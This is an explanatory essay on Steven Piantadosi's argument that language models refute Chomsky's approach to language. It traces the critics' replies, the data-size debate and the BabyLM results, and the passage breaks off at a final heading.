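# How Steven Piantadosi's "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language" shaped the debate over language models and linguistics

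## What Piantadosi argued in 2023 and what the 2024 chapter added

Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted the paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* in early 2023 on LingBuzz, the open archive of generative linguistics. He published a revised version in 2024 in a book honouring the linguist Dan Everett. He argues that systems such as ChatGPT have learned English grammar in a way that Noam Chomsky and many of his followers had said was impossible, and that much of Chomskyan theory rested on that claim.

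Generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky began in the 1950s, describes a language as a mental system of formal rules or principles, which linguists try to state exactly. Chesi (2025), writing as a generative linguist in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, says the basic test of a theory is whether it can generate and recognise all the sentences that native speakers accept, and no others. In Minimalism, the programme's current form, a single operation called Merge builds most of a sentence's structure. To derive "Alice scolds Bill", Merge first joins two words into the set {scolds, Bill} and then adds the subject, giving {Alice, {scolds, Bill}}. On this account, sentences are nested structures, regardless of how they sound when spoken.

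Universal grammar is the inborn, language-specific knowledge that generative linguists say lets children acquire such a system. Their main argument for it is the poverty of the stimulus: children know more about their language than their input could teach them. In the usual example, a child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude either that the first "is" moves to the front or that the main clause's "is" does. The two rules give different results for "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain." Moving the first "is" produces "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?", a mistake children hardly ever make. If children rarely hear sentences that would show them which rule is right, yet still choose correctly, they must already favour rules based on structure. This argument concerns what children start with and leaves open how they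 learn from there. In Scientific American's *Chomsky's Theory of Language Learning Dead?*, a defender responded to an earlier article declaring the theory dead by arguing that Chomsky had never offered a theory of language acquisition.

A language model starts with no grammar. It is a neural network with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and engineers train it to predict the next word or word-piece in text. The network assigns a probability to every candidate. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Jeffrey Elman showed in 1990 that a small network trained this way learns some grammar. Modern models train on far more text, often hundreds of billions of word-pieces, and use a mechanism called attention, which lets a prediction draw on words far back in the text. When ChatGPT wrote Piantadosi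 a story about ants, it repeated the name of their leader, Alex, from dozens of words earlier. Older models that used only the last few words could not have done this.

### Fitting parameters, comparing theories

Piantadosi's first step is to treat a trained model as a theory of language, a proposal he takes from the linguist Marco Baroni. He explains it with a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can write one equation that holds both possibilities:

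F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

Here F is the force, r the distance, and α a number to fit to measurements. The force falls off as 1/r if α is 1 and as 1/r² if α is 0. At a distance of 2, for example, the first law predicts a force of 0.5 and the second a force of 0.25, so a measurement of 0.25 would mean that α is 0 and the inverse-square law holds. Real measurements are noisy, so the physicist would settle the dispute between the two theories by choosing the α that makes the whole set of data most probable.

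Piantadosi (2024) then rewrites the equation so that nobody could read the laws off it:

F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator is just a more complicated way of writing r², so the two equations are the same. Piantadosi argues that a network resembles the second equation, but with billions of parameters instead of one. In his view, the network contains a theory, and finding out what it is takes further scientific work. He grants that the comparison hides a difference, since the physicist wrote both laws into the equation beforehand, whereas nobody writes candidate grammars into a network. His critics pressed hardest on whether something no one can yet read should count as a theory.

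The second step is a record of the models' performance, much of it on tests that other researchers had already built. SyntaxGym, a public collection of 39 test suites with about 4,000 sentences, checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical version of it. For example, a model should prefer "The author that the senators hurt is good" to the same sentence with "are". A variant of GPT-2, a 2019 model, got nearly 90 per cent right. Piantadosi complains that no Minimalist had entered a grammar for comparison. Chesi accepts the complaint and agrees that mainstream versions of Minimalism cannot perform adequately on tests this broad.

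### The principles under attack

Piantadosi infers from that record that seven generative principles have failed, since engineers built none of them into the models. The principles are that syntax is separate from meaning, that probability is no help in studying grammar, that grammatical representations are discrete, that learning needs a tightly constrained space of possible grammars, that the machinery of grammar is minimal, that hierarchical structure is innate, and that language is closely tied to thought. The inference is good against the claim that no learner could acquire grammar without a certain inborn principle, since one learner that does so is enough to refute it. The inference is much weaker against the claim that human children happen to have the principle.

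In 1957, Chomsky offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. He concluded that grammar is independent of meaning and that word statistics could not account for it. Language models have no separate component for syntax, and they store a word's meaning and its grammatical habits together in one long list of numbers. So Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like Chomsky's. The results included "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully" and "Brown shimmering rabbits hop merrily". Each has two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb, in the same order as the original. He took this as evidence that a system that mixes syntax with meaning can still separate them when asked. He noted one weakness, which was that the sentences were not thoroughly meaningless, probably because meaningless text is rare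 in the training data.

The linguist Dan Milway criticized that weakness in *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*. Milway objected that people rarely hear meaningless language either, yet can still produce it, so the model did not behave like a human here. Milway added that nobody could repeat the test, because OpenAI had kept the model closed and had since moved ChatGPT to another one. Piantadosi answered that copying the syntactic form was the impressive part, and that his critics had never checked whether people given the same prompt would avoid sensible word pairs.

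He is right that the comparison is missing, but he was as responsible for running it as they were. Ten imitations of a five-word sentence are weak evidence anyway, because a short template would produce the same pattern. Piantadosi himself cites older and better evidence that statistical models can handle the sentence, from Fernando Pereira in 2000 and Kristina Gulordava and colleagues in 2018.

The dispute over probability is just as old. Chomsky wrote in 1969 that the notion of the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless one". Piantadosi replies that Chomsky was thinking of models that merely count neighbouring words. In a modern network, probability supplies the error signal that drives all the learning. Probability also measures simplicity. An event with probability 1/8 takes three bits to record in an efficient code, because 1/8 is (1/2)³, and more probable events take fewer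 bits. The parameters that make a text most probable are therefore the ones that compress it best. This ought to interest Minimalists, who prize economy, and Chesi similarly defines a good grammar as one that captures more data with fewer instructions. But the size of the instructions matters too, so a network with billions of parameters may compress the text very well and still be an enormous theory. Piantadosi himself says that the models' representations are maximal, whereas Minimalists want minimal ones.

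Piantadosi returned to the question about the accordion to argue against innate hierarchy. ChatGPT moved the correct "is" and then formed ten different questions from the same sentence. He argued that the architecture allows a rule based on word order, and that the model learns a structural rule from its training text. He added that the puzzle about which "is" to move arises only if speakers derive questions from statements, and that the models give no reason to think they do. ChatGPT's success shows that a learner can acquire hierarchical rules that aren't built in, but not that a child's few years of speech would be enough. Piantadosi acknowledged this but predicted that small data would suffice "with small architectural tweaks".

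He also answered an older objection of Chomsky's, that no child could learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds, or about three years. The objection assumes that a learner sets parameters one at a time. In a network, one sentence with the subject before the verb may change millions of them at once. Chomsky's arithmetic would also rule out learning in the human brain, which has some 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each.

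### Language and thought

Chomsky describes language as a system for expressing thought, which people use chiefly for talking to themselves. Piantadosi argued against this using evidence from both language models and people. The models of 2023 wrote fluent, grammatical prose but made mistakes in simple logic, which he called a proof of principle that syntax can exist apart from robust reasoning. In people, aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and a 2016 review by Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley describes how patients with it can often still reason, do mathematics, navigate and work out what others are thinking. Brain imaging also shows regions that respond to language but not to other tasks.

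The leading models of 2026 reason well, so there are no longer grounds for thinking that the gap between fluency and logic is a lasting feature of language models. An older model that was fluent but illogical still shows that fluency without logic is possible.

The remaining evidence comes from patients who lost their language but can still think. It shows that thought can occur without language, but not the reverse. Language models were supposed to show the reverse, and the two together made a stronger case than either alone. The patients also lost their language after it had played whatever role it has in mental development, and a Chomskyan may reply that the damage cut them off from a grammar they still possess. The evidence is still awkward for anyone who holds that people reason in sentences. But it predates ChatGPT and doesn't depend on it, so this item hardly belongs any longer on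 a list of things that language models refute.

### The quarrel over method

Chomsky calls his approach "Galilean" because it looks for underlying principles and does not try to fit masses of raw data. In a 2012 interview he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer fed endless videotape of the view from a window. He said the computer would predict what happens outside better than physicists could, but would give nobody any understanding.

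Piantadosi first replies with the gravity example, arguing that fitting can be a way of choosing between theories. His second reply concerns complex systems such as stock markets and beehives, where simple rules for individuals produce collective behaviour that no one could have guessed from the rules. He argues that a scientist can test principles for such systems only by running a simulation and seeing whether the familiar large-scale patterns appear. Generative linguists, he says, reasoned informally from principles to consequences and did not compare their starting assumptions with very different ones, including neural networks. He also finds their explanations shallow. They present Merge as the simplest possible operation, and he asks by what measure it is simpler than, for instance, the error-correcting procedure that trains a network.

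Piantadosi thinks several parts of Chomsky's approach will last: the insistence that mental structure is real, the search for what in human cognition makes language learnable, the interest in children as creators of language, and the habit of asking why languages are as they are. He credits the tradition with documenting less widely spoken languages and with discovering whole classes of puzzling sentences that any theory has to explain. Some of these involve "islands", phrases from which a speaker cannot extract a question word, as in the impossible "What did Ann meet the man who bought?" He even thinks that something like the generative principles may turn up inside the models, learned from text and spread over many connections.

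### From preprint to tribute volume

Piantadosi's preprint was online by 17 March 2023, the date on one of the first replies, *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023). An early version of the preprint quotes an essay that Chomsky and two co-authors published in the New York Times on 8 March. More replies followed, including *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), and Piantadosi added a postscript in the summer to answer them.

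In part of the postscript, Piantadosi responded to criticism of his wording. Milway had called the title a category error, arguing that one can refute a claim but not an approach. Piantadosi replied that people readily say behaviourism was refuted, and that refuting an approach means showing that its core assumptions probably do not work. He conceded to Kodner and colleagues that "relatively unconstrained" would have described the models' learning better than "unconstrained". He maintained his main argument and complained that few of the critics had addressed the failings he saw in Chomskyan linguistics.

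Piantadosi's preprint with the postscript still has the original abstract, so the abstract changed after that version. The original opens by saying that the arrival of language models "undermines virtually every strong claim" generative linguists have made for the innateness of language. The 2024 chapter cuts that sentence and mentions innateness only later in the abstract, where Piantadosi says he will describe why the models "undermine strong claims for the innateness of language". It also drops the word "entire" from the claim that the models bypass the "entire" framework.

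Piantadosi also removed Chomsky's name from some of the criticisms in the body. For example, he changed "Chomsky and others" in the preprint to "many" in the chapter when describing who had declared the models' success with syntax impossible. But he did not soften the argument itself. He kept the title, and in both versions he wrote that large language models "essentially lay this issue to rest", referring to the poverty of the stimulus.

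The chapter's Zenodo record is dated 5 July 2024, and the whole book, *From fieldwork to linguistic theory* (Gibson and Poliak 2024), appeared that September. The early preprint was already laid out as a book chapter, so the paper was intended for the book from early on. Piantadosi had also presented the paper on 8 June 2023 at an MIT event also called *From fieldwork to linguistic theory*, where his talk was scheduled last before Everett's closing remarks.

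A book dedicated to Everett was a natural place for a paper arguing against Chomsky. Edward Gibson, who edited the book with Moshe Poliak, had Everett as co-adviser for his doctorate and visited the Pirahã people of the Brazilian Amazon in 2007. Everett had gone there as a missionary in 1977, learned the Pirahã language, and reported in 2005 that it lacks recursion, the placing of a phrase inside another of the same kind, such as a clause within a clause. This challenged a 2002 proposal in *Science* by Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch that recursion was a core feature of human language. Pullum (2024), in *Daniel Everett on Pirahã syntax*, recounts the bitter attacks that followed on Everett's integrity and his work.

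Piantadosi also uses Pirahã as evidence against linguistic universals. He writes that, "perhaps most damningly", not all languages appear to be recursive, and in the postscript he presents this as the most striking case of a supposed universal that was not universal. He cites Everett's article and a 2016 study of Pirahã texts that he wrote with Everett, Gibson, Richard Futrell and Laura Stearns.

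The claim that Pirahã lacks recursion remains in dispute, and it would prove less than Piantadosi suggests even if everyone accepted it. Defenders of the 2002 proposal say that recursion belongs to the human capacity for language, which a particular language may leave unused. Pirahã would then be evidence against the idea that every language has recursion, but humans could still have an inborn capacity for it. Piantadosi also has a more general argument that does not depend on Pirahã. He and Gibson published a calculation in 2014 that establishing any universal statistically would take on the order of 500 independent languages, probably more than now exist.

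## Whether a language model counts as a theory of language

English speakers say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They also say "The man laughed", but not "Someone laughed the man", and instead say "Someone made the man laugh". Children learn which verbs behave like "roll" and which behave like "laugh" without being given a list. At least 40 other languages have similar restrictions. *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics* (Ambridge and Blything, 2024) argued that language models are the best theory available of how speakers learn such facts. The study is the most direct support for Piantadosi's proposal that a trained model is itself a theory.

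### The test on verbs

Many theories of grammar say that speakers have a mental dictionary that lists the participants each verb allows. The entry for "laugh" allows one participant, the person laughing, while the entry for "roll" allows a second, who causes the rolling. That explains why "Someone laughed the man" is wrong. But in acceptability judgements, where speakers rate how natural sentences sound, some bad sentences are rated worse than others, and these theories are not detailed enough to predict by how much.

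Adele Goldberg's account comes closer. She works in usage-based linguistics, which holds that grammar emerges from the statistics of language use and from remembered patterns. On her account, a learner who keeps hearing "made him laugh" where "laughed him" would have served concludes that people avoid the second form. The strength of the effect is a probability:

P("X made Y laugh" | a situation in which the learner might expect "X laughed Y")

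A rough estimate is the verb's occurrences with "made" divided by its total occurrences in both constructions. A verb that a child hears 95 times with "made" and 5 times in the direct form would score 0.95, so the direct form should sound bad. Several studies have found this pattern.

Ambridge and Blything complain that someone still has to decide what to count. "She laughed him out of town" has an object, but it isn't clear whether it should count as a use of the direct form. Uses of "drop" are even harder to classify, since people drop balls, prices, their guard, players from a squad and new videos. Researchers have also used at least three different formulas for the calculation. Ambridge had built simple computer models of this kind of learning, and their predictions matched people's ratings well, but he had to specify which constructions and aspects of meaning mattered and count the examples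 by hand.

A large language model needs none of that preparation. Ambridge and Blything used text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. After some practice with a five-point scale, the model rated how well each sentence in pairs such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark" described the same event. They compared its ratings with those adults had given in a 2020 study by Ambridge and colleagues. For each verb they took the difference between the two sentences' ratings, which cancels out anything that lowers both, such as a rare word. The model's differences correlated with people's at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.90 for the sentences without "made" and 0.84 for those with it.

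A correlation of 0.92 means that the model's ratings account for about 85 per cent of the variation between verbs. But the comparison was uneven. The dictionary theories lost because they included no numerical predictions, and Ambridge and Blything do not report how Goldberg's measure or Ambridge's own earlier models would have scored on these sentences.

The model might also have learned facts about familiar verbs one by one. To test this, Ambridge and Blything invented three verbs meaning particular ways of laughing, falling and disappearing. OpenAI had by then withdrawn text-davinci-002, so they used a less capable model and measured which version of each sentence it rated as more probable. This was the version with "made" every time, by about 75 to 25.

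This second test is weak. All three verbs should fit better with "made", and their scores fell within a fifth of a point of one another. A model that favoured "made" with any unfamiliar verb would have produced the same result. Testing a fourth invented verb that described a way of rolling would have shown whether the model was using the verbs' meanings.

### Where the theory is supposed to be

Ambridge and Blything argue that "the model is the theory". They reject the complaint that nobody knows what the model is doing, because thousands of lines of computer code specify it exactly. An anonymous reviewer objected that English speakers also give reliable judgements, yet no one calls a speaker a theory. Ambridge and Blything replied that engineers built the models and could have built them differently, with better or worse results, so the engineers' choices amount to a theory of how people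 acquire language.

That reply works for the learning procedure, but not for what the model learned about particular verbs. The same code, trained on Japanese text, would produce a model of Japanese. Whatever distinguishes "roll" from "laugh" lies in the billions of numbers the model acquired in training, which nobody can read. With text-davinci-002, outsiders could not read the code either.

Ambridge and Blything cite Piantadosi in part of their defence, for the argument that a theory need not be intuitively comprehensible and the suggestion that models may need less text than they get. They adapted their experiment's design from a 2023 study by Kyle Mahowald, and Ambridge had been collecting ratings of such verbs since at least 2008. Their study would probably have been possible without Piantadosi's paper, but its title might have been less combative.

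Ambridge has since turned against language models. In a 2026 commentary on an article by Mahowald and Richard Futrell, he called them a disaster for intellectual life and the environment, and wrote that he would uninvent them if he could. But he still thinks they have changed the study of child language. In 1979 Steven Pinker mocked the idea that children could learn grammar by noticing which words occur in the same places, warning that a learner who heard "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" would go on to say "must rabbits". Ambridge answers that language models start with no grammatical rules or categories and do not make such mistakes. He takes them as proof that such learning is possible, and thinks the only question left is how it works.

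This claim is smaller and safer than the 2024 one, because a system can be proof that something is possible without being a theory of how people do it. But the proof covers only what the learner starts with. It does not establish that a trained network contains nothing like a rule, and Piantadosi himself expects that it may contain something like one.

### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Rawski and Baumont answered Piantadosi's preprint in March 2023 with a single page, "Modern language models refute nothing". They accused him of the fallacy of affirming the consequent, in this case inferring that a model works as people do because it behaves as they do. They gave an example from astronomy. The old Earth-centred system predicted the planets' paths well, while the Sun-centred theory, in words that Fulton (2023) quotes in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, "predicted worse, yet explained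 far more". Fulton's own example is a machine whose moves at cards match those of every professional player in the world. He sees no reason why its principles should explain a card player's mind.

Piantadosi agreed that his argument was not deductive and replied that very little in science is. Someone who uses thermodynamics to predict how a steam engine will behave, and gets it right, has reason to believe thermodynamics. He pointed out that statisticians formalise this kind of reasoning with Bayes' rule. Applied to the present case, the rule is:

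new odds = old odds × P(match | people work like the model) / P(match | people work differently)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that people work like the model. If a flexible network would match people's sentences nine times in ten whichever way people work, the fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A match is evidence that people work like the model only to the extent that it would be less likely if they worked differently. So Piantadosi answers the charge of bad logic, but Rawski and Baumont can use the rule he appeals to to restate their objection. The steam engine was also a poor example, because in 1824 Sadi Carnot correctly worked out what limits an engine's efficiency while believing that heat was an indestructible fluid.

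Kodner and colleagues argue that telling whether two systems share a mechanism requires evidence about their internal workings, because systems that behave alike can work differently. A digital clock and an analogue one can show the same time, and jets and birds both fly. They list several reasons to think that language models and people also work differently. Neuroscientists doubt that brains could carry out the error-correcting procedure that trains a network. GPT-3 could also consult the last 2,000 or so word-pieces exactly, which no human memory does.

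Kodner and colleagues' best evidence comes from children's mistakes. Children learning English, German or Spanish often apply a regular pattern to an irregular verb, as in "feeled" for "felt". Such errors make up 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce in the studies they cite. Applying an irregular pattern to a regular verb, as in "wang" for "winged", is far rarer, at about 0.2 per cent in English. Many children also get worse for a while after they discover the regular pattern and start to overuse it. Neural networks have become much more accurate since the first attempts in 1986, but as of 2023 they still did not reproduce this pattern of errors.

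In his postscript, Piantadosi does not directly answer the comparison with birds. He wrote that failures on particular examples may mean little while the approach is so new, since a closely related network might succeed. This argument is reasonable for one odd sentence but less convincing for errors that researchers had been trying to reproduce for almost forty years. Researchers could use errors of this sort to tell one mechanism from another.

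The comparison with flight is limited, because even though a jet reveals little about a bird's muscles, it does show that flight is possible without feathers. Kodner and colleagues allow that a model can prove some procedure possible, but they deny that success alone makes it a plausible account of the human mind. Piantadosi needs only the proof of possibility for his attack on innateness, but to call a language model a theory of human language, he needs it to be a plausible account of the mind.

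### Prediction without explanation

ChatGPT correctly turned Piantadosi's sentence about the accordion into a question, but Milway objected that Piantadosi could not explain how it did this. Generative linguists want that explanation, so a model that does not provide it cannot replace their approach. Piantadosi had compared language models to scientific models of hurricanes and pandemics. Milway observed that those models are built around equations from physics and biology, and that nobody thinks hurricane models have made physics obsolete.

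Kodner and colleagues similarly used Piantadosi's gravity example against him. They argued that classical mechanics had supplied both laws and the fitting only chose between them. They suggested the three-body problem as a closer parallel. Physicists have no general formula for how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and a neural network can predict the motion well, but no one proposes replacing Newton's theory with the network.

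Piantadosi conceded that "we do not, at present, know how the models achieve this". But he argued that their method works very well and is almost certainly not Chomsky's, so whatever principles lie behind it are the most promising ones for linguistics. He also denied that a scientific theory must be one that people can grasp. He said there is probably no simple account of why an IBM share costs what it does, or why a particular oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on his eyeball, and that physicists use quantum mechanics even though they find it baffling.

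These examples don't help him much. Quantum mechanics is hard to picture, but physicists can write down its equations and apply them to cases no one has measured. A gas molecule's path is extremely complicated, but the theory of gases is not. In both cases scientists can state the theory and lack only an intuition or a detailed forecast. With a language model, they have the forecast but can't state the theory. It is also odd to be nearly certain that the models' method differs from Chomsky's while admitting that nobody knows what the method is.

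His counterargument is stronger. He noted that generative explanations are also incomplete, since no one can say how the brain stores a principle of grammar, let alone how genes could specify it. He added that factors such as memory, word frequency and the flow of conversation may account for some of the facts that generative linguists explain with elaborate theories.

But even a shallow explanation can rule out some possible languages. Kodner and colleagues give the example of "she walks". In Minimalism, the verb copies its person and number from the subject. This copying depends on sentence structure, so linguists do not expect to find a language whose verbs always agree with the third noun in the sentence. The prediction might be false, and finding such a language would refute it. A model trained on English yields no comparable prediction about other languages.

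Researchers might still find a theory of language by studying a network. Kodner and colleagues call understanding how the models work a genuine research problem. But if that work succeeds, the theory will be the researchers' description of the network rather than the network itself.

### What speakers know and what they manage to do

Generative linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Katzir argued that language models have no such division. His example was "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". Most people can't follow this sentence when they first hear it. Given time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died, so the difficulty was in their memory, not their grammar. GPT-3.5 failed on a similar sentence, and failed again when Katzir told it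 to think longer. He concluded that when a model gets a sentence wrong, the fault is in its knowledge.

Piantadosi did not reply. In the paper, he had listed the distinction among the methods that engineers had ignored without harm, but that doesn't answer Katzir's point that a theory of people must explain why they recover from errors. The example is weaker now, because current models can work through a problem before they answer and often correct a first attempt, so more time can help them. It remains open whether they recover for the same reason people do, by gaining access to something they already knew.

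Katzir also argued that language models cannot tell what is likely from what is grammatical. He gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. The model chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical here because the subject, "duck", is singular.

Piantadosi answered examples of this kind by arguing that single sentences cannot decide between theories. Both sides would have to agree on a set of phenomena and run their systems on all of it, and generative linguists had no system to run. This reply mostly succeeds. A model can also keep the two notions separate. When it rates a sentence from one to five, it estimates how likely each rating is, not how likely the sentence is. Ambridge and Blything's model did well at that task.

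Katzir made the stronger argument about probability in general. He pointed out that even if probability drives learning, a learner can use it to choose a grammar that contains no probabilities, and that some generative linguists propose this.

Generative linguists can also use the distinction between competence and performance to discount the result on verbs, because ratings are performance. A speaker's grammar might exclude "Someone laughed the man", while memory, familiarity and plausibility make some violations sound worse than others. But then they need a theory of those other influences that predicts the ratings, which Ambridge and Blything challenged them to produce.

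### The argument moves inside linguistics

By 2025 some linguists were separating Piantadosi's claim about theories from his claim about innateness. Stefan Müller, a syntactician who had commented on a draft of the paper, doubted that language models are theories but thought that they make innate grammar less plausible. These views are compatible because a language model can be a counterexample to a claim about learning without explaining anything. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) thinks that language models are good candidates for tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case.

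Cristiano Chesi, himself a generative linguist, took Piantadosi's paper as a sign that generative linguistics was in crisis. In a 2025 article that the Italian Journal of Linguistics published with replies, he warned that the field must meet higher standards of formal and empirical rigour to survive. Hao (2025) replied in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* that the crisis reflects generative linguists' limited social ambitions and has little to do with rigour.

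Both diagnoses may be right. Mainstream Minimalism would need more than greater ambition to pass broad tests such as SyntaxGym. But these tests had been public for years before ChatGPT, and so few generative linguists felt any need to enter them that they were probably not trying to persuade the people who did.

Chesi concluded that the models do not refute the generative paradigm, which is consistent with his demand for rigour. An explicit grammar that passed the same tests would answer Piantadosi's complaint that generative linguistics has no such entry, and unlike a network, it would include a statement of its rules.

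## How much data a learner needs and which languages it can learn

A language model can show that children could manage without inborn grammar only if it learns from about as much language as children hear. The models of 2023 learned from far more. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion word-pieces in training, whereas a child hears at most about ten million words a year, by the figures Kodner and colleagues use. They made this gap the first of their objections to Piantadosi. For a three-year-old, the comparison is:

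300,000,000,000 / 30,000,000 = 10,000

A child who hears ten million words a year would need 30,000 years to hear as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, gave a larger gap in an interview for Stanford Engineering. He compared 500 billion words for GPT-3 with 15 million for a child of 16 months, a ratio of more than 30,000. Counting GPT-3's training text in words instead of word-pieces, which are a little shorter, would hardly change these comparisons. Piantadosi put the factor at "at least a few thousand" and said it was probably the models' most important limitation as an account of how children learn.

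### What the extra text teaches

Piantadosi answered that little of this text goes towards learning syntax. Companies train on everything they can find because it helps with reasoning, facts and long conversations. He cited a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues which found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words already encode most syntactic and semantic features. Children also learn what words mean by looking, touching and watching other people. So if a model needs billions of words to work out meaning from text alone, that is little evidence of how many words children need.

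Piantadosi then wrote that he would "preregister a prediction of yes" on whether a model with small changes to its architecture could learn from a small amount of data. Scientists preregister a prediction by stating beforehand what result would confirm it, but he named no test, score or number of words, so readers have to decide what would count as success.

Kodner and colleagues distrusted the evidence from small models because of how researchers had tested them. Zhang and colleagues used BLiMP, a large collection of sentence pairs that works much like SyntaxGym. Kodner and colleagues inspected the pairs on subject-verb agreement and found that the subject stood right next to the verb in two-thirds of them. The rest had another noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the first noun was always the subject. A model could therefore get every pair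 right by making the verb agree with the first noun, a rule that ignores sentence structure and would fail on "Behind the sheds a dog sleeps". Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, defend the use of language models in linguistics but concede that even a model that only counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, though not as well as a neural network.

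They also argued that a successful learner must favour some languages over others, because results in learning theory show that no learner can acquire every computable language from a feasible amount of data. Piantadosi replied that choosing among many hypotheses need not take much data, because each bit of information can halve the number remaining. Twenty observations that each did so could pick out one hypothesis from 2²⁰, or about a million.

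But most sentences are far from ideal observations. Hearing "Is the dog hungry?" a thousand times would not help a child decide which "is" to move in the sentence about the accordion. Piantadosi is right that a large space is not an obstacle in itself, but the poverty of the stimulus argument is about whether children hear the informative sentences, and only experiments on realistic input can test that.

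### The BabyLM Challenge

In January 2023, before Piantadosi posted his paper, Alex Warstadt and colleagues announced the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. They planned it independently of Piantadosi, who cites it as a future source of evidence. One track is limited to 10 million words and another to 100 million. Much of the text is transcribed speech or writing for children.

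The larger track allows roughly as much input as a ten-year-old has had. Kodner and colleagues thought this too generous, since children learning English use agreement and many of the main sentence patterns by age three or four, after about a third as much input. The smaller track allows even less than that.

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo won both tracks in 2023. Their model chose the right sentence in about 80 per cent of BLiMP pairs after training on 10 million words and about 85 per cent after 100 million, where guessing would give 50. They won again in 2024 with about 81 and 86 per cent. Individual people score about 89. Llama 2, which Meta trained on some two trillion word-pieces, scored about 84 in the organisers' comparison, so 20,000 times as much text brought no advantage on this test. On a test of basic world knowledge, however, the 2024 winner scored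 only about 58 per cent even with 100 million words, where guessing would again give 50. This is the pattern Piantadosi expected if most of the data teaches something other than syntax.

The winning changes were also of the kind he had predicted, in that neither involved nouns, verbs or phrases. The 2023 model learned which earlier layers each layer of the network should draw on. The 2024 model was trained to fill in missing words as well as to predict the next one.

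Still, BLiMP has the shortcuts Kodner and colleagues found, and choosing between two sentences is easier than producing one. The winning models were also trained on the same text many times, so they had more training than the word limits suggest. From 2025, the organisers allowed no more than ten passes through the text.

Some repetition may be realistic. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, describes an experiment by Uri Hasson's group at Princeton, published in *Science*, that used recordings of what eight children heard in their first thousand days. The group trained a separate model for each child on 20-millisecond pieces of sound, in the order the child heard them. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over that day's speech again, to imitate memory consolidation during sleep. The models took about a simulated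 year to recognise the sounds of English, then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children. Models without the nightly review had trouble learning words even when they were given plenty of speech.

This is the closest match yet to a child's input, and it removes an advantage that other models get from text, where words are already separated. But it concerns sounds and words, while Chomsky's argument was about syntax.

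Frank was still unimpressed by the standard models in August 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). This is compatible with the BabyLM scores, because a model may usually prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair and still be unable to say anything sensible, especially if it knows almost nothing about the world. Frank was also describing an unmodified model from 2019, while Piantadosi's prediction allowed for changes. But a three-year-old can both recognize grammatical sentences and produce sensible ones, and if the test includes producing them, the prediction has not yet come true.

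### Learning to ask questions

Turning statements into questions tests syntax better than an overall score does, because researchers can see which rule a network has learned. They train it on questions that fit both the word-order rule and the structural rule, then test it on sentences like the one about the accordion. The result shows the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well.

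Early results went against Piantadosi. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald's 2026 reply to commentators on their article, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, learned a rule based on word order. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues reported that recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, both learned the surface statistics well when trained on transcripts of real speech to children. But when forming questions, both behaved more as if they had learned the word-order rule than one based on sentence structure.

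Kabir Ahuja and colleagues got a different result in 2025 by changing the network's task. Earlier experiments had often trained the network only to convert statements into questions. Ahuja and colleagues trained it to predict every word, including the words of the statement, and it learned the structural rule from the same training sentences. In their Bayesian explanation, a grammar with nested phrases describes the whole collection of sentences more compactly than a grammar of word sequences does, so ordinary statements provide indirect evidence about questions. A child might likewise learn the right rule without hearing the crucial question.

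This weakens the traditional argument, which focused on how rarely children hear such questions. But the sentences came from a small artificial grammar and were much more regular than conversation. Yedetore and colleagues had also trained models to predict each next word, using real speech to children, and those models did not learn the structural rule. So the experiments show how a learner could find the rule from indirect evidence, but not that the evidence in a child's first three years is enough.

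Models have even more trouble with rarer constructions. In "Which letter did Ann burn without reading?", "which letter" is the object of both "burn" and "reading". Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested models on sentences like this and on related ones such as "What did Mary buy and Sue sell?" They reported in 2024 that even models trained on far more words than any child hears did not reliably prefer the grammatical versions. They concluded that the text contains too little evidence for the pattern, so people who master it must also rely on something besides what they hear.

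Their results are good evidence against Piantadosi's statement that the models "capture almost all key phenomena". They don't show that what the models lack is specific to language, since a different general-purpose network might succeed on the same text. Better results from newer models would not support his position either if they came from training on even more text.

### Languages that nobody speaks

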